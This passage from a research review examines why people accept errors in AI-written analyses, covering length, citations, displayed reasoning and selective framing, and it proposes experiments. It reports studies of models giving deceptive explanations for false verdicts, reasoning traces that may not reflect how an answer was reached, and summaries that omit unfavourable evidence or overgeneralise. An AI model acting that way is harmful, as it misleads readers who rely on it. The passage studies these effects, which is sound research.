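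The models wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the models had to match the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims they made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and their lead over debaters who had practised against them fell from 4.1 points to zero. Confident wording did not explain the lead, since the models used fewer intensifying words than the debaters did.

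The restriction reduced length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. In a separate comparison, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. But the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion, because the restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the debaters did after practice and were no more persuasive. Practice raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies about 4.6 claims per conversation afterwards.

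The number of arguments is a cue in the sense used here only if people take it as a sign of a strong case, and they may not. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that each claim may instead add a little persuasion, or that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing.

### What a change of attitude shows about missed errors

Like other studies of persuasion, these two did not measure whether people accepted false claims. Someone who hears 37 claims may change her mind because of the accurate ones. She may even have noticed a false claim but found the rest of the argument good enough.

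One 2026 result comes closer. After each conversation, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (correlation 0.05). People also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This suggests they noticed few of the errors, but a single rating of the whole conversation cannot show which claims they believed. Someone can also recognise a false claim and put it down to an honest mistake.

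The follow-up gives a little evidence against the idea that people evaluated the models' arguments less thoroughly. Attitudes that people form with little thought tend to fade faster. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, about 5%. So the models' effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders', although the human figure is too imprecise to conclude that the models' effect lasted longer.

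To measure missed errors directly, the researchers could pick several accurate and inaccurate claims from each conversation and ask the participant whether each is true. A second group would judge the same claims without having had the conversation. If the conversation raised belief in inaccurate claims as much as in accurate ones, the model would have persuaded people without informing them.

### Technical vocabulary and credentials

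Maynard's argument about fluent prose also applies to technical terms, which should be a weaker sign of competence in a model than in a person. But the argument doesn't show that readers rely on these terms to judge competence. In Oppenheimer's experiments, needlessly long words made readers think less of the writer, though specialist terms may improve their opinion.

The closest experiments vary who is speaking. In a 2022 study by Hoogeveen and colleagues, 10,195 people in 24 countries rated meaningless but profound-sounding statements as more credible when they came from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) repeated the test with language models and added two equally meaningless statements that used physics terms. These terms changed the scientist's rating only a little but made the guru much less credible. Technical vocabulary may therefore make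 speakers less credible when it doesn't suit them. However, the models' ratings don't show how people would respond, and two statements of each kind are too few for a general conclusion.

Calling an AI system an expert may be less persuasive than calling a person one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people found an argument less persuasive when it was labeled as coming from an "AI expert" than from a human expert. A credential can also backfire when people don't believe it. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) gave learners feedback on their programming and told them it came from either an AI or a human teaching assistant. Learners who didn't believe in the human assistant wrote shorter and simpler programs than those told the feedback came from an AI. The researchers did not assign anyone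 to disbelieve the label, so these learners may have been less engaged to begin with.

None of these experiments varied the vocabulary of AI-written analyses known to be correct or wrong. Doing so is difficult because technical terms are hard to add without changing the content. In the clinic analysis, "a relative reduction of 25%" is the technical way to say that missed appointments fell by a quarter. But "relative" also reminds a trained reader that the quarter applies to the 800 missed appointments rather than to all 4,000, which helps her find the mistake. A fair test would change only terms unrelated to the error, for example by replacing "missed appointments" with "did-not-attend events".

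### Citations

When a human writer cites a source, she has probably read it, and readers can check whether she reported it accurately. A model can attach a made-up citation to a false claim. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) refers to a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI fabrications by May 2026. Lawyers had filed some of these fabrications in court, including citations of nonexistent cases.

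In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether the mere presence of citations raises trust. They had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions on anything they liked and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people saw relevant citations, found by searching the web for the finished answer, and others saw random ones taken from other people's questions. Each citation was a number in square brackets that showed its web address when the person moved the mouse over it.

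Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so at least some people noticed whether the citations were relevant.

Ding and colleagues also report that even random citations raised trust, but their data support this less firmly. Adding their regression estimates suggests a rise of 0.13 points over no citations (0.394 − 0.268). Combining their raw averages with the same gap between random and relevant citations suggests about 0.26. They report no overall test of this difference, and their analysis treats the ten ratings from each person as independent. If those ratings have a modest correlation of 0.1, as assumed in the earlier sample-size calculation, either estimate is uncertain by about 0.3 points in each direction.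 The data are therefore compatible with either a useful boost from random citations or none.

The study did not check whether the answers were correct, so it cannot show that citations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people rely less on wrong answers. When answers in that experiment came with neither sources nor an explanation, people agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the correct ones, a d′ of about −0.33. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard questions, and the wrong answers were more plausible than the correct ones.

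### Did checking lower trust, or did distrust lead to checking?

In the study by Ding and colleagues, people moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. They trusted those 193 answers less. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have started to doubt it when they saw an irrelevant address. Or some people may be sceptical by nature, and so both check more and give lower ratings.

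Ding and colleagues favour the view that people doubt an answer before they check its citations, which fits a philosophical account of trust as the willingness not to monitor someone. They also found that ratings did not fall for the questions after a check, which suggests that irrelevant citations had not destroyed people's trust in the chatbot. But a bad citation could still have lowered trust in the one answer it belonged to. People rated each answer only once, so the ratings cannot show whether the doubt came before or after the check.

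The measure of checking is also crude. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw only one. People are more curious about five numbers than about one, but they are also more likely to move the mouse over one of the five by accident. And a web address can show that a source is off the subject, but not whether a relevant source supports the claim.

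An experiment could settle the direction of cause and effect between trust and checking sources. Participants would rate how much they trust an answer before seeing any citation. The researcher would then ask a random half to open the source, and everyone would rate the answer again. The first ratings would show whether doubtful people check more when they have the choice, and the second would show whether checking changes trust. Half the sources should support the answer and half should not, because opening a good source should make a reader more confident.

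### Honest notes about sources

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied answers from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds documents and a model writes an answer from them. They showed people a better and a worse answer to the same question and asked which they trusted more, then asked again after adding truthful notes about the answers' sources or coverage. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing the notes and in 165 afterward.

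This shows that people can use honest information about sources, but the notes made the task easy. For example, according to one note, the worse answer had "no traceable origin". The study also had only 21 participants, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. "Worse" meant that the answer lacked sources or left out part of the subject, so some of these answers may have been accurate.

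Some participants said they preferred an answer to a factual question because its sources looked authoritative, but they dismissed sources as unnecessary on matters of taste, such as the best Marvel film. Specific examples, accurate or not, also made answers seem trustworthy. An experiment on citations should therefore use factual questions and keep the examples the same in every version.

### An organisation's name

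Readers may trust an answer because of whose website it appears on. This is often sensible, because an airline or a hospital can lose money and reputation if it misinforms people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information from its chatbot and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. But an airline can be responsible for an answer that nobody there checked before the customer read it.

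Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies for evidence about organisation-backed advisers. They found few direct studies of real ones and called the effect of a branded interface "understudied". Most of the evidence comes from quizzes, search tasks and simulated advice. The studies tend to record whether people relied on an answer, but not whether they doubted it or tried to check it. So they rarely show whether an organisation's name prevents doubt or merely makes checking seem unnecessary.

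Organisations often warn users that an AI system can make mistakes, but these warnings do little. In a randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 400 people received advice with a disclaimer, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or an answer they had to work out for themselves. Each approach reduced overreliance in some settings but generally didn't help people rely on the right advice. This looks more like a change in criterion (how readily people accept advice) than in sensitivity (how well they distinguish good advice from bad).

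A researcher could test the effect of a source's name by showing clinic managers the same flawed analysis under either a general chatbot's name or a health authority's. A third version would carry the authority's name and add that its staff had reviewed the analysis. If only the third version made managers more likely to accept the errors, they would be responding to the claim of review rather than to the name.

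### An experiment that separates the four cues

In real AI output, a long answer is often also confident, technical and full of links, so separating these cues takes a factorial design. With two levels of each of the four cues, every analysis needs 2⁴ = 16 versions. The clinic analysis might vary like this:

| Cue | Without it | With it | What to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "would probably save" | "will save" | Change all claims alike, not only the false one |
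| Vocabulary | "missed appointments" | "did-not-attend events" | Leave terms that bear on the error unchanged |
| Length | 100 words | 200 words | Add no checkable claims and don't repeat the conclusion |
| Citations | None | Three links | Use real, relevant pages that neither repeat nor correct the error |

Another group could read long versions in which the extra 100 words contain ten true but irrelevant facts. If these versions raised acceptance more than ordinary padding did, the number of claims would affect acceptance separately from the number of words.

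Each reader judges eight correct and eight wrong analyses. In the basic group, every cue appears in half of the correct analyses and half of the wrong ones, so no cue helps readers tell them apart. In each of four other groups, one cue tracks accuracy and appears in six of the eight correct analyses and two of the eight wrong ones. Before the test, readers in every group judge practice analyses with their group's pattern of cues and learn after each one whether it was correct.

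These groups matter because the same habit can be harmful or helpful. Suppose readers accept 60% of correct analyses and 45% of wrong ones without a cue, and 70% and 55% with it. If the cue is useless and appears in half of both kinds, they accept 65% of correct analyses and 50% of wrong ones overall, a d′ of 0.39. If it tracks accuracy and appears in 75% of correct analyses and 25% of wrong ones, they accept 67.5% and 47.5%, and d′ rises to 0.52 even though they are no more careful.

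The main comparison is therefore between how much a cue raises acceptance of wrong analyses when it is unrelated to accuracy and how much it does so when it tracks accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between these two effects, the researcher needs about 200 readers in each of the five groups, before allowing for differences between texts. She should also log which links readers open, since citations might raise acceptance by making readers feel they don't need to check the sources.

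If a cue has the same effect in both groups even after practice, readers are applying a habit whether or not it works, as Maynard's hypothesis predicts. If the effect disappears when the cue is useless, readers can unlearn the habit once they see how often it fails. In that case, developers would have reason to show users how accurate the model's confident or well-cited answers have been, since ordinary users seldom get that feedback.

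## Explanations and displayed reasoning

Readers can test an argument in a way they can't test a confident tone. If the clinic analysis gave only its recommendation, a manager could doubt it but could not find the mistake. With the figures, she can notice that the estimated number of appointments saved by reminders is higher than the number patients miss.

The same text also gives her reasons to agree, because it mentions a trial, a price and patients who may still forget, as a careful analyst would. An explanation can therefore make her better at telling right analyses from wrong ones (higher sensitivity), more likely to accept any analysis, right or wrong (lower criterion), or both.

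### How the model reached its answer

Many people take a model's explanation as an account of how it got its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Nine treated its responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, some because it laid out steps and others because it named sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea.

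The sceptics had good reason to doubt the explanations. To get explanations of both correct and wrong answers for their main experiment, Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend. It wrote a fluent justification either way. A reasoning trace is a little different, because the model writes it before the answer and the answer may depend on it. But the displayed steps may not be the ones that determined the answer, and users cannot check this without access to the model's internals.

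A manager can check the clinic's arithmetic without knowing how the model arrived at it. But if she takes the reasoning trace as evidence of careful reasoning, it matters whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. A trace that considers two objections and dismisses them is reassuring only if the objections could have changed the answer.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

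In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people each answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The questions came from two children's books of surprising facts. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither. The last two columns of the table below are derived from the paper's agreement rates.

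| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations clearly made people readier to agree, lowering c by about 0.25 with or without sources. There is little sign that they improved people's judgement. They raised d′ by 0.16 without sources and lowered it by 0.05 with them, and both changes are uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction. People rated the justification for wrong answers as highly as the justification for correct ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7, without sources). When a wrong answer came with an explanation, 28% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 65% when it came alone.

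Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers revealed the error by contradicting themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Nineteen people commented that they had rejected answers because Theta had contradicted itself.

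People still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions, close to the 73% they accepted when wrong answers came without any explanation. The contradictions may only have cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation. They also arose by accident in three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable from the start.

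### Missing steps and agreeable verdicts

Park and colleagues planted errors in explanations of moral judgements, and readers noticed missing steps least often. If we count a reader who reports no error as accepting the explanation, the detection rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. Readers did far better than in the experiment with Theta, probably because the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and they could often find the error in the text or the picture.

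Readers can point to a contradiction in the text, but they may not notice a missing step because they fill the gap with a premise of their own, without asking whether it is true. Park and colleagues suggest this explanation but concede that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention, in which case readers made no serious mistake by overlooking them. Missing steps were also the most common error in explanations that six AI models wrote without planted mistakes.

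Readers also reported errors slightly more often when the wording was hedged (50.4% of explanations) than when it was unchanged, and less often when it was confident. This effect of tone was largest for missing steps. Tone hardly changed readers' agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected its effect on error reporting.

Trust in the system correlated with agreement with its verdict at 0.82, and Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust mainly reflects whether they like the outcome, whatever the quality of the reasoning. This result comes partly from what they asked. Readers first rated their agreement with a moral judgement and then said whether they would trust the system to make similar ones. Someone who thinks the judgement is wrong should say no, even if it is well argued. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation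 also doesn't show that people who agree look less carefully at the reasoning.

Readers who missed a planted error in an explanation trusted the system about as much (3.12 out of 7) as readers whose explanation had no error (3.23), so a missed error gives readers no reason to be more careful next time.

### When the reader knows more than the model

An argument with no false steps can also mislead if the reader knows something relevant that the model doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. A formula determined which candidates were worth hiring, based on ratings of education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on personality fit. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's recommendation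 for each. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI knew the personality rating. For the other 20, only the participants knew it, and the researchers told them the AI did not. One group saw the message "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. Another saw brief reasoning, and a third saw an extensive version with three lines of argument that reached the same recommendation.

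| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, equal information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All the differences from the group without reasoning were statistically significant except the rise to 90.0% (p = 0.053). But they were small, since four percentage points is less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions. Extensive reasoning raised agreement no more than brief reasoning did, which counts against the idea that people simply respond to the amount of argument.

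Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning crowds out what people know. The agreement figures fit this, because people should have relied on the AI less once they knew more, and those who were shown reasoning cut back less than those who weren't. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Each group's gain is its accuracy on the second 20 decisions minus its accuracy on the first 20, and reasoning had modestly improved accuracy on the first 20, when the AI was the better judge. The group shown reasoning would therefore gain less even if both groups decided equally well at the end. The more direct test is how often each group accepted *wrong* recommendations in the second 20 decisions.

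It's also unclear whether the reasoning itself persuaded people. Participants who saw the reasoning read text that appeared word by word, while the other group watched a spinner. The study could have included another group that read text of the same length describing the task, without any argument. This comparison matters because even an empty reason can make people more likely to comply. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, people complied more often with a request when it came with a trivial reason.

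### Arguments for false headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its verdict. The 589 participants, recruited online, rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict ("This is false"), and others saw a verdict with an explanation. The AI was GPT-3, an old model. It was sometimes wrong, and its explanation then supported the wrong verdict. The main results concern news headlines.

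A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Explanations therefore made the deception more effective, but the verdict alone produced about 70% of the total effect.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings. A reader who already rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move up only one point if the AI confirms it, but down three if the AI denies it.

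The researchers then checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be true if the explanation was. A valid explanation could therefore rest entirely on false claims. People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation was invalid, about as much as explanations had added. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the study, infers that better reasoning skills could help protect people.

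That is possible, but the study gives it only weak support. Each headline had one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, and some headlines are easier to believe than others. The result for true headlines also doesn't support it. The AI was arguing that these headlines were false, so readers who recognized an invalid argument should have believed the headline more. The estimate was in the opposite direction (−0.31), although it was not statistically significant. MIT Media Lab also describes the invalid explanations as unrelated to the headline, which is easier to notice than a subtle gap in a relevant argument.

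Participants who scored well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly less affected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's subject believed the headline slightly more after a deceptive explanation, though their self-rating may reflect confidence more than expertise.

### What it costs to check

Most of these results suggest that explanations make people more likely to agree. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this depends on how much effort checking takes. A reader can accept the answer, solve the problem herself or check the explanation, and she tends to choose whichever seems most worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the problem, so people had little reason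 to use the explanation. Checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, for example, took roughly as much reading as answering the question.

Suppose a clinic manager knows that one in five of a model's analyses is wrong. Accepting a wrong one would add 60 minutes of work later, so accepting without checking takes an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. Doing the analysis herself takes 30 minutes and, for simplicity, always gives the right answer. Checking a short explanation takes 5 minutes and catches four-fifths of errors, for an average of 5 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 60 = 7.4 minutes. A long explanation takes 15 minutes to check and catches the same share. The second column shows the average times if a wrong decision would take 300 minutes to put right.

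| | Mistake costs 60 minutes | Mistake costs 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | 12 | 60 |
| Do the analysis herself | 30 | 30 |
| Check a short explanation | 7.4 | 17 |
| Check a long explanation | 17.4 | 27 |

Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less time than solving the problem herself and less time than she would expect to lose by accepting the analysis unread. When a mistake would lose her 60 minutes, checking the long explanation takes much less time than doing the analysis, but she would lose even less on average by accepting it unread. If only one analysis in 50 were wrong, accepting would lose her 1.2 minutes on average, and even the short explanation would not be worth 5 minutes of her time. Readers therefore have less reason to check a more accurate model's work, and may be more likely to miss the errors it still makes.

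Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice in harder mazes, but made no difference in easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted less wrong advice when correct answers earned more money. Because the studies deliberately varied effort and rewards, they are better evidence about causes than the accidental contradictions in Theta's answers.

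A maze is unusually easy to check, however, because anyone can trace a route without special knowledge. The manager may not know how good she is at checking. If she believes she catches four-fifths of errors but, like Park's readers, catches only two-fifths when a step is missing, she will stop checking too soon and feel surer than she should. The effort of checking better explains why people skip an explanation than why they read one and still miss the mistake.

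Raw reasoning traces take especially long to check. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions, or perhaps 45 minutes of reading. The software described in the paper divides a trace into labelled phases with short summaries, and readers can open any phase to see the original text. In a study, 18 people understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort from two such displays than from the raw text. But understanding a strategy is easier than finding a mistake in it, and the summaries, which a second model writes, could leave out the faulty step.

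Explanations are therefore most likely to help when a mistake shows in the steps and the reader can recognise it without more effort than the decision warrants. This is true of a maze, and of the fraud-screening analysis if it shows the 180 guilty claimants beside the 990 honest ones. It was not true of most explanations for Theta's wrong answers, which were consistent and covered subjects readers knew too little about to dispute. In such cases, an explanation mainly gives readers reasons to agree, and a link to a reliable source is more useful. The hiring experiment shows a different risk, because checking every step would not have revealed that the personality rating was missing.

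### An experiment that separates the steps from the answer

Kim's contradictions and Danry's invalid arguments appeared by chance, and Park's moral judgements had no settled right answer. A better experiment would assign sound and faulty steps at random, for both correct and wrong recommendations. This is possible because faulty reasoning can reach a correct conclusion, and valid reasoning from a false figure can reach a wrong one. Here are four versions of the clinic analysis, each of which compares the saving with the service's £15,000 cost:

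| | Valid steps | Faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice: don't buy** | Reminders prevent a quarter of the 800 missed appointments. That is 200, worth £12,000. | The missed share falls by five points, and 5% of 800 is 40, worth £2,400. |
| **Wrong advice: buy** | The missed share falls from 20% to 10% (the trial found 15%). That is 400 appointments, worth £24,000. | Reminders prevent a quarter of all 4,000 appointments. That is 1,000, worth £60,000. |

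Two more groups would see only the recommendation, correct for one group and wrong for the other. Everyone would have the trial report. Across all the texts, half the correct recommendations should favour buying. Before reading, people would say what answer they expected. Afterwards, they would judge the recommendation and the reasoning separately and mark any step they thought was wrong.

If readers follow the argument, a faulty step should make them less likely to accept either recommendation. If the steps only reassure them, all four versions should increase acceptance by about the same amount compared with the recommendation alone. If readers judge an argument by its conclusion, their ratings of the reasoning should reflect what they expected beforehand, whichever steps they saw.

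The researcher can use the same experiment to test whether the effort of checking stops people from doing it. The analysis would stay the same, but half the readers would get the trial report as a 40-page file and the other half would get only the page with the result. If effort is the obstacle, readers with the single page should accept the misquoted trial result less often. Both groups should accept the "quarter of all 4,000" equally often, because nobody needs the report to catch that mistake.

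## Framing, selection and omission

The AI in the hiring experiment could give misleading advice because it lacked the personality rating. An analysis can mislead in much the same way when its writer has all the evidence but passes on only part of it. The conclusion may be wrong even if every sentence is true, so a fact-checker who checks the sentences one at a time would find nothing to correct. The mistake is in the choice of what to include, whereas fluent prose or a confident tone can distract a reader from a mistake in the text itself.

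### One trial and two accurate summaries

A hypothetical employment agency tests job coaching on 4,000 unemployed people under 25. It gives a coach to 2,000 of them, chosen at random, for £600 per person. The agency has agreed to extend the scheme if it costs no more than £5,000 for each additional person in work after a year.

| | With a coach | Without a coach | Additional people in work | Cost of each |
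|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work after 3 months | 900 of 2,000 | 600 of 2,000 | 300 | £4,000 |
| In work after 12 months | 1,040 of 2,000 | 960 of 2,000 | 80 | £15,000 |

Coaching helped people find work sooner, but the others nearly caught up, so by its own rule the agency should end the scheme. (The 80 is uncertain by about 62 either way, but even 142 additional people in work would cost about £8,500 each.) If a manager asks a language model to summarise the trial, it might produce this:

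> The agency gave job coaching to 2,000 unemployed people. Three months later, 900 of them had jobs, compared with 600 of the 2,000 people without a coach. The coaching cost £4,000 for each additional person in work. After a year, 1,040 of the coached people had jobs. We recommend extending the scheme.

Or it might produce this:

> The agency spent £1.2 million on job coaching for 2,000 unemployed people. A year later, 1,040 of them had jobs, compared with 960 of 2,000 people without a coach. That is £15,000 for each additional person in work. We recommend ending the scheme.

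Every figure in both is correct. A manager who sees only the favourable summary will probably compare £4,000 with her £5,000 limit and approve the extension. That summary goes wrong in four ways, which can also occur separately:

- It answers a different *question*. Coaching did help people find work sooner, but the agency wanted to know how many more would be in work after a year. Users can cause this themselves by asking how a scheme helped rather than whether it was worth the money.
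- It uses a flattering *comparison*. Everyone started without a job, so 1,040 people in work looks impressive beside zero. It looks much less impressive beside 960.
- It leaves out *evidence*, namely the 960 people who found work without a coach.
- Its *conclusion is wider than its evidence*. The trial covered only people under 25, and the summary refers to "unemployed people".

A careful reader may notice that the 1,040 is given without a comparison, but she can't work out the 960 from the text. Other true facts about coaching wouldn't help her do so, though they might make the case more persuasive. If she already favours coaching, she may not look for a comparison.

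### The disease problem

Research on framing grew out of a simpler case, in which only the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 people read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain outcome.

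Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither choice is a mistake. The problem is that people's preferences reversed when only the wording changed. A framing effect therefore differs from false acceptance, which requires a wrong answer. Readers of the disease problem can also undo the frame by subtracting 200 from 600, but they cannot use arithmetic to recover evidence that a writer has left out.

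*Framing Matters* (2026) argues that work on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts.

### Summaries that changed shoppers' minds

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the labels differed in 26% of cases. The researchers then showed 70 people either original reviews or AI summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original.

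This is good evidence that a distorted summary can change a decision, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers chose extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), only 1.4–2.2% of the product summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models toned down praise more often than they invented it.

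The university's announcement opens with the claim that customers are "32% more likely to buy" after reading a chatbot's summary, and mentions the choice of extreme cases only later. Its headline conclusion is therefore wider than its evidence. (The 32 is also a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, 84% is about 62% more than 52%.)

A sentiment label is a crude measure of distortion. A peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper pointed out that many texts mix praise and criticism, while the method puts each into one category. The label can also miss an important omission. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a summary that described a headlamp as bright and versatile but left out the product reviewer's complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port. A summary that kept only one of those complaints might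 get the same label as the review, even if the missing complaint was the one that mattered to the buyer.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied what happens when people read both a summary and its source. In a preregistered experiment, 278 people rated four products after reading a description, then a positive or negative AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that a summary moved attitudes about 0.89 points towards its verdict on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and 0.39 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence in either position, so reading the source after a summary can still change a person's mind. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even where the summaries had influenced them more.

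However, the experiment doesn't isolate framing. Wang and colleagues made the negative summaries by editing Amazon's real ones, so that a camera's "fast" autofocus became "slow", which is a different claim about the camera. The experiment doesn't test omission either, because both versions covered the same features.

### Research findings that lose their limits

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models and looked for conclusions that went beyond the evidence. They checked whether the models had turned findings about particular people into general statements (such as "parental warmth is protective"), changed past-tense results to the present tense, or turned descriptions into recommendations.

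Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such generalisation. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for a summary, the number rose to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3. Asking for accuracy often raised the number further, from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, although it lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31 to 24. These models date from March 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

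A short text can avoid such changes. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original text and did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Some of these changes are probably harmless, since "the drug reduces pain" may be a fair conclusion from a large trial that found it "reduced pain". General statements are also hard to disprove. For example, "parental warmth is protective" doesn't specify how many children it protects. A fact-checker might therefore pass many of these statements.

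The study did not test readers, so it measures how often models overgeneralise, not how often people accept the overgeneralised text. A follow-up could give doctors either the original abstract or an AI summary and ask whether they would prescribe the drug to a type of patient the trial had excluded. If more of the doctors who read the summary said yes, the omission of the trial's limits would have affected their decisions.

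### Writing assistants that suggest one side

A model can also select evidence while someone is writing with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

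*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments with 2,582 people that tested possible explanations and a remedy. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, some people wrote about standardised testing with autocomplete suggestions that favoured it, some read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and some had no help. The suggestions moved attitudes nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with no help, and had a larger effect than the list.

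The choice of arguments therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because people who read the list also saw only one side. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or the favoured arguments may have come to mind more easily. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions, but these people were not a random group.

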